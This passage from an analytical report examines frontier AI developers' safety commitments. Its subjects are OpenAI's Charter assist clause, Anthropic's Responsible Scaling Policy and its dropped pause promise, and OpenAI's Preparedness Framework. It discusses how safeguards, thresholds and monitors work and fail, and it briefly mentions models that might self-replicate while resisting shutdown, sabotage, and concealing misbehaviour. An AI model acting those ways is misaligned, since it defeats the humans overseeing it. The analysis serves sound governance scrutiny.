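Under its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI would have stopped making revenue-sharing payments once it reached AGI. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the deal so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. OpenAI's leaders can now describe a system as AGI without affecting those payments, but doing so might still imply, perhaps unintentionally, that the time for assisting a rival has passed.

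OpenAI's leaders have also become more positive about competition than the Charter was, at least in business. Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, says that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. This doesn't strictly conflict with the Charter, which warns about competition in the last stage before AGI. Competition might be useful for years and only become dangerous then. But if Altman's forecast is right, OpenAI has already reached that stage.

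The November statement also suggests how OpenAI could use the Charter itself to object to stepping aside. Combining two of the leading developers would put more power in fewer hands, and the Charter opposes undue concentrations of power. Altman and Brockman proposed a different remedy for the race, one that doesn't require any developer to leave it. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

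The clause would most naturally apply to Anthropic, a rival with which OpenAI has a poor relationship. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived more slowly without their rivalry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between them for a race toward ever more powerful models. This is close to the race that OpenAI said in 2018 it wanted to avoid, and it makes OpenAI less likely to judge Anthropic's values generously. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who grasps the stakes, but he was arguing for restraint in general, which doesn't require OpenAI to help Anthropic build AGI first.

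OpenAI's leaders appear to have said nothing about the clause in the second half of 2026. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI sided with the company, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the result does little to clarify whether OpenAI must ever step aside for a competitor.

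### Does the clause still do anything?

Outsiders can cite the clause when questioning OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask how the company reads it, since both restructuring agreements refer to the Charter, and a regulator's question is harder to ignore than another critic's. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and has no seat on the company's board. He may be sympathetic to such questions and is in a position to raise the clause himself, but nothing public shows that he has.

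The assist clause also matters in arguments about OpenAI's purpose. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The clause is strong evidence for the coalition's reading, because a company whose purpose was to build AGI first wouldn't promise to help someone else do it. If OpenAI argued that it had to weaken a safeguard or loosen nonprofit control to keep up with its rivals, critics could reply that under its own Charter, losing to a careful rival is acceptable.

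Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, called the Charter a "smokescreen" in a declaration he filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, alongside a brief from a group of former OpenAI staff. In his view, the Charter had helped OpenAI attract and keep idealistic people without putting any real check on its growth or its pursuit of AGI. Markov had moved to Anthropic by then, so he was criticising a competitor, and his complaint was about the Charter as a whole. But he had worked under the Charter, and OpenAI's conduct gives his view considerable support. When Google caught up, OpenAI declared a code red, and there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI asked whether Google or Anthropic might qualify for assistance.

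Even if the clause is a smokescreen, as Markov charges, its promise to put safety ahead of winning may well have influenced where some researchers chose to work, because they believed it. If so, OpenAI benefited from the clause years ago and has not yet given up anything in return.

The history of the Microsoft contract also favours the sceptics. OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated away the contract terms that depended on AGI, which had large sums attached, but OpenAI has left the assist clause alone. Simon Willison, a programmer who traced the AGI wording on OpenAI's website, found the Charter unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI's leaders may still believe in the clause, but more likely they have never expected to give anything up because of it. A company that thought it might soon have to hand its work to a rival would want to know who makes the decision and on what evidence, and OpenAI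 has published neither.

### The verdict in each sense

The assist clause's condition almost certainly hadn't been met in November 2023. The case that it had been met by March 2026 was weak, because it relied on a leaderboard to show which company was nearer to AGI. Since about September, the condition has probably been met if Altman's forecast is roughly right, "before we do" means "before OpenAI builds AGI", and Anthropic counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious. That reading of "before we do" is the more natural one given the clause's purpose, and counting Anthropic is reasonable if "safety-conscious" describes an attitude. The forecast is the weakest of the three assumptions, but it is OpenAI's own, so the company would find it awkward to reject.

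OpenAI has never said whether the condition has been met, or which of those three points it would dispute.

OpenAI has not acted on the clause either. Had the 2023 talks succeeded, the result would have been much like the assistance the clause describes, but the directors held them to deal with a leadership crisis, and they collapsed almost at once. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google since.

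## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pause it dropped

Anthropic is the rival to which OpenAI's assist clause would most naturally apply. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause training or release unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

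### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. A chess program is at ASL-1 because it obviously can't cause a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much.

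A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50 percent success rate on a set of test tasks. It didn't define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as misuse filters and attempts by experts to get around them, had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with that level's safety procedures.

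To detect danger in time, Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods, so a more efficient method counts as extra computing power. Because a model could become dangerous between tests, Anthropic aimed to set its warning thresholds at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. In the worst case, a model would reach a threshold just after one test and grow almost fourfold before the next. Its effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 (6/4) before it became dangerous.

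If an alarm went off and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause and study the risk. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

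This promise is much more usable than the assist clause because it has specific tests, a schedule, and a condition for restarting. Its main weakness is that Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and a member of its own staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board on whether the company had complied.

### Exits in the original text

Anthropic could resume training if it decided that a test had been "overly conservative", provided it first wrote new tests and updated the policy. The policy needed some provision like this because a test designed to give early warning will sometimes be wrong. But a company with an expensive training run on hold has a strong incentive to conclude that the test was too strict.

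The board could also change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

The policy also made an exception for emergencies. If "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

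Ordinary competition didn't release Anthropic from its commitment to pause. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, which a footnote said was to avoid a "race to the bottom". A rival's model posing a catastrophic risk didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. Anthropic's 2026 argument for dropping the pause is hard to reconcile with this footnote.

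### Looser rules, and the first use of ASL-3

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic doubled the longest interval between tests to six months and removed the sixfold buffer. A model that could copy itself would now prompt further testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

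The most important change was to the standard of proof. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was stricter in one way, because a company that couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous would have to treat it as dangerous. It also made compliance harder for outsiders to check, since they can more easily see whether a model passed a named test than judge whether an argument is good enough.

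Anthropic admitted several small lapses under the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it said current methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, which means the safety margin had been partly guesswork.

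In March 2025, version 2.1 split the AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate scaling. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups. Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the core promise.

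Later that month, Anthropic used the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, on its new model Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They were ready, so it didn't need to pause. This is the best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's behaviour, because the company chose more protection when it was unsure whether the policy required it.

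The timing of version 2.2 is less impressive, because Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before having to meet it. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. That seems plausible, but it would be more convincing if a launch hadn't been imminent.

### The February 2026 rewrite

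On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached the lower AI research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding safety standards are mostly in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that the developer of a model that dramatically accelerates research be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by top-tier states couldn't steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe.

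The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
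| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it at least matches those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

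Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and only one rival can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic doesn't have to delay because of a clear lead, since it has none, and it doesn't have to delay to match its competitors, since they aren't all careful. The policy therefore contains no promise to stop in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous kind of race. OpenAI's assist clause has the same gap, since OpenAI only has to step aside for a safety-conscious project.

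The delay conditions also depend entirely on a model's ability to speed up research. A model that helped people make biological weapons but did little to speed up research wouldn't trigger them. Anthropic still promises to protect such a model with safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't provide them.

An outsider would find these triggers very hard to check, because they depend on what rivals have built but not released. Anthropic concedes that it too will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and that it will have to use its best judgement.

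### The case for dropping the pause, and the replies

Anthropic argues that the public's safety depends on the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while the others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 5, for a total of 6. If the careful developer pauses, only the careless developer's risk remains. That risk could rise to 7 points if the careless developer feels free to take fewer precautions, which would make the total higher than before the pause. If the careless developer instead slows down because it no longer feels pressure from a competitor, and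 its risk falls to 4, the pause reduces the total by a third.

Some of Anthropic's own later findings suggest that a pause would slow rivals at least a little. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the company's August 2026 risk assessment, describes the assessment's list of ways Anthropic's work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers train on the outputs of its models without permission, and some use Claude in their own AI research. Anthropic's ideas spread, and its commercial success attracts investment. If Anthropic stopped advancing, some of this help would end. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI and Google would still have plenty of momentum of their own.

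Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose. It could have widened the emergency exception to cover reckless companies as well as rogue states, while keeping the duty to consult governments and explain itself in public. That would have kept stopping as the default, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic continues by default and has to stop only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

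The best defence of the rewrite is probably that it was honest. If Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they wouldn't stop alone while careless rivals kept going, it was better to tell the public in advance than to keep making the promise and break it later. They also weren't avoiding an immediate pause. If a model had crossed the lower research threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), and it had already published a report of that kind for Opus 4.6. The higher threshold, which required safeguards beyond ASL-3, was more likely to force a stop.

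Mowshowitz objects that the idea was to decide in advance what to do when a threshold is crossed. He argues that a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing shouldn't count, so it should honour the threshold even when it thinks doing so is a mistake. He accepts that developers should sometimes relax their rules on good evidence, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision is pending.

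In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards together. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, but the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose. Anthropic also set itself public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met one target nearly three months early, in October, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The new policy seems to produce some safety work, but it doesn't require Anthropic to finish that work before scaling further.

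### The February Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first assessment under the new policy, focused on Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by its models and of their use in making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

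This test is much easier to pass than the old one. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready, whatever the benefits of continuing. A company weighing its own costs and benefits can decide that staying at the frontier is worth a missing safeguard, and it has a large financial interest in deciding that.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about automated research with access to some non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating and noted significant problems with the rigour of the argument. This doesn't mean the risk was high. The review gave Anthropic no reason to stop under the policy, because the policy lets outside reviewers criticise but not halt anything.

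### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where its delay conditions didn't apply. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and it seems to be no more than that, since a company can always consider pausing. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

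Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" capable groups make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such groups would otherwise have to recruit. About eleven weeks later, in August, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant groups significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On a plain reading, they may well have met the old one. The change had limited practical effect, because the company planned to respond at this threshold by extending its existing protections to more uses, which would not have caused a delay under either wording.

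The most recent revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, redefines the threshold for automated research, on which the promises to delay depend. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably involve automation. "Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress.

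Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for an effective gain of 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so the rate has doubled when developers achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive would probably fall well short of that, since research also needs chips and time for experiments.

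The rate of progress must double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose the annual gain would have fallen from 9 times to 3 times without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9. Two years at 3 times make 9, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened. But the rate is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend needn't turn into a runaway one. That is a fair point about runaway progress, but it means AI could be doing half the work of advancing AI without Anthropic having reached its threshold for automated research.

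### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models up to 15 July. The most capable was an unreleased system called Model 2. It was somewhat better than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model, though the size of its lead varied by measure. It led by about 1.5 points on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. But it correctly diagnosed 62.8 percent of a set of past technical problems from inside Anthropic, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85 percent.

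Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that this was one of them. Axios also reported that Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding and data generation. Keeping such a model in-house protects the public from misuse, but does little about the danger that AI will speed up the building of more powerful AI, because that work happens inside the company.

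Anthropic justified continuing by arguing that Model 2 wasn't "highly capable", so the promises to delay didn't apply. It said that its models couldn't replace its whole research staff, and that Claude, which was writing a large majority of the code for its products and systems, had made research significantly faster but not twice as fast. It also rated each of its main risks as low and argued that the benefits of staying at the frontier outweighed them. These benefits included safety research, support for regulation and a good example for other developers.

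Anthropic also regarded the doubling threshold as an early warning. It most feared an effective gain of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ times in a single year. At its illustrative baseline of 9 times a year, a gain of 10³ would take a little over three years, and 10¹⁰ about ten and a half. If the dangerous range starts at 10³, a doubling of the pace should give some warning, but nobody knows how much, because that depends on how fast the acceleration grows. If AI improves its successors quickly enough, the pace could go from double to triple in a very short time.

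Measurement was the weakest part of the case. Anthropic acknowledged being less confident than in earlier reports because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered improvements. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can't show whether the latest one is slightly or far better. Anthropic had to rely more on its general index, comparisons with its own staff's work, and judgement.

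In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards. In August 2026, similar doubt led to a less confident rating of "low", and development continued. The policy's wording helps explain the difference. From 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so uncertainty counted against continuing. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so uncertainty now mostly counts in favour of continuing.

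Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Much of its argument rests on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, points out that many of the other claims depend on this one, because a clean record is reassuring only if a model couldn't have hidden its misbehavior. Mowshowitz was inclined to rate the risk "medium", but noted that Anthropic doesn't strictly define these words. The policy also doesn't specify a rating at which Anthropic would have to stop.

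### The threshold Anthropic did declare

Three months later, Anthropic announced in a 10 November amendment to its share prospectus that it had reached the threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The finding reflected the models Anthropic expected to build and its general pace of progress, not what its current models had shown. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model hadn't met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on expected progress.

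This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer declaring that it has reached one of its own most serious thresholds. The declaration doesn't seem to have required any delay. Anthropic would have had to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors could show their models were safe. Altman was predicting AGI inside OpenAI by the end of the year, and none of these competitors has publicly shown its models to be safe by Anthropic's standard. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but this looks voluntary.

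The 2025 policy would probably have required more. Its higher research threshold, a dramatic acceleration in the rate of scaling, is close to what Anthropic declared in November, and reaching that threshold required safeguards beyond ASL-3. In August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's protection against the theft of its models was still at ASL-3 and didn't cover attacks by nation-states. Unless that had changed a great deal by November, Anthropic couldn't have trained the models it was expecting without breaking its old promise. The comparison is inexact because the definitions aren't identical, and Anthropic might have revised the old policy anyway. But it suggests that the February rewrite removed a commitment to stop that would have applied within nine months.

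### The filters that were off

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, introduced in May 2025, included automatic filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that, from then until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found many of the vendors' checks inadequate.

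Anthropic then had a model search all the contractors' messages. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap on a large scale, but weaker evidence that nobody asked a few careful questions, since an automated search could miss those.

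Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, but it retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". In February it had listed real-time filters among its protections without considering the contractor platforms.

The 2025 policy, which promised not to deploy dangerous models without the required safeguards, was in force for roughly the first nine months of the gap. Whether Anthropic broke that promise depends partly on how the contractors are classified. Since 2024 the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, as long as Anthropic used access controls and monitoring. But the vetting was poor, and the setting had turned off both the monitoring and the filters. So the contractors' access seems to have fallen short of the standard even if they counted as trusted.

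The policy required Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough from the threshold. It hadn't been able to show that, yet it had deployed the models to tens of thousands of people without the required filters. Anthropic could reply that it applied ASL-3 protection in 2025 as a precaution and never established that the models were dangerous enough to need it. If they weren't, the gap was harmless, but the policy required the filters even without proof of danger.

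The old condition was therefore probably met, but only for deployment on those platforms. The appropriate response would have been to cut off the contractors' access until the filters worked. The gap would not have required Anthropic to stop training, because the security of the models' weights wasn't at issue and the company could run the filters once it knew they were off. The 2023 promise referred to Anthropic's *ability* to comply, so a strict reader could argue that a misconfigured setting wouldn't have triggered any pause.

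Nobody knew the condition had been met, so it was never declared. The case resembles the fictional one of Larch in March, except that Anthropic's tests of its models hadn't failed. The company had correctly decided that it needed a safeguard but hadn't noticed that the safeguard was missing for part of its traffic. No outsider could have discovered this, and Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Mowshowitz describes another problem from the same report, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

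If Anthropic found such a gap today, it would have to report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it had described, but it no longer has a published promise to withhold the model until the filters work.

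## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2026 Astra pause

OpenAI's written scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, was first published in December 2023. It requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the highest danger level until the company has set out the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI has kept this rule, while Anthropic dropped a similar one in February 2026. The rule had no practical effect until August 2026, when OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out the highest level for a new model called Astra.

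### High and Critical

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

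For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools but no human help, it can write working attacks on many important systems that are hardened, meaning that they have extra protection. The attacks must use flaws "of all severity levels" that the software's makers don't know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

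At High, OpenAI can keep training the model with strong security in place, but can't release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with High cyber ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

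OpenAI must have "specified" its safeguards before it continues, which is a weak requirement because writing down what a safeguard must do is enough, even if building it will take months. A second rule partly makes up for this. While OpenAI develops a Critical model, its safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is much higher than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI would have to produce each new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and keep up that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would produce three new generations before OpenAI could confirm that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI can also declare the threshold met earlier if it has an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level.

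### Who decides, and how a halt ends

OpenAI's staff write up the results of automated tests for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the group isn't sure, it can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by human experts. It then makes a recommendation, which top leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

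OpenAI uses both test scores and "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a model was Critical even if OpenAI published every score. To reduce the risk of underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and treats the result as the least the model can do.

No outsider has to approve a restart. OpenAI writes the Critical standard and decides whether it is good enough. The advisory group will "strive" to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This goal makes sense for choosing a filter or an access rule, but it gives OpenAI a reason to avoid stopping everything even when a model is Critical.

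### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The 2023 version had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. If the score with safeguards was high, OpenAI could continue developing the model but couldn't release it. If the score was critical, it also had to stop development. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the idea of separate thresholds for release and further training.

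Under both versions, OpenAI can continue developing a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough. The 2023 version required OpenAI to make that judgement by grading the risk that remained after safeguards. The 2025 version has no such grade. It also dropped the two lower risk levels, which OpenAI said had not affected how it used the framework.

OpenAI also loosened the timing of its tests. The 2023 version called for tests at least every time a model's effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2025 version has no fixed schedule. OpenAI tests before deployment, and it tests during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk before release. This is a serious weakness in a rule about halting development, because a model could become Critical months before its planned release.

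In the 2023 version, OpenAI also said it would test models fine-tuned (trained further) to bring out dangerous abilities. The 2025 version mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI might do before publishing a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time that OpenAI had left this change out of its list. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from a commitment.

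The rule on halting also covers fewer dangers than before. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of topics for further research, which have no thresholds, and it now handles political persuasion under other policies. If a model could survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, OpenAI's planned response would be to start tracking that ability formally. OpenAI argues that it doesn't yet understand these threats well enough to measure them. This may be true, but it means that OpenAI could discover such a model with no rule in place that requires the company to stop.

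### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI "could adjust" its requirements for a type of danger if another developer builds or releases a model rated High or Critical for that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened. It would then have to judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer, with evidence to support that claim.

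There is a sensible reason for this clause. If anyone can already download an unguarded model that writes cyberattacks, strict filters on OpenAI's model may do little to stop attackers while hindering people defending their systems. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to satisfy the more reckless the rival is, because once a very dangerous model is freely available, almost nothing OpenAI does will add much to the total. The condition about staying more protective isn't demanding either, since even one weak filter is more protective than none.

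Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI and another careful company are at 8, and both have this clause. A careless company then releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. Each careful company could drop to 4, but neither could use the other's drop as a reason to go below 3. The least careful developer therefore determines how far the others can lower their safeguards, but companies with the clause can't keep lowering theirs in response to each other.

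OpenAI says it has to stay ahead of a careless rival "to avoid a race to the bottom". Anthropic used the same phrase in 2023 to justify leaving rivals' models out of its baseline altogether.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made it. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account without acknowledging it publicly. When the advisory group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards for a particular model without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

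OpenAI doesn't appear to have used this exception for Astra. In its main posts about the model between 7 August and 3 September, it never cited a rival's release as a reason to lower its requirements.

### The version for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy describes its top tier of cyber ability in almost exactly the same words as the Preparedness Framework uses for Critical, but it has no rule on halting development.

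METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early scaling policies and listed conditions for halting development among their shared elements. OpenAI's new policy comes closest to such a condition where it says OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that OpenAI might refuse approval if the risk were too high, but the policy makes a clear promise only about deployment.

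Because of the omission, OpenAI would probably not be liable for a fine under California's law if it ignored the rule on halting. Not For Private Gain points out that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer policy as that framework.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer policy a watered-down version of the old one, noting that it mostly applies to models OpenAI has released and that OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The criticism is fair about stopping development. The two policies differ less on outside testing, because even under the older one OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only when it thinks a model warrants it. The newer policy is broader in some respects. Its definition of serious harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident,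 and it also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model.

### Astra, from July to September

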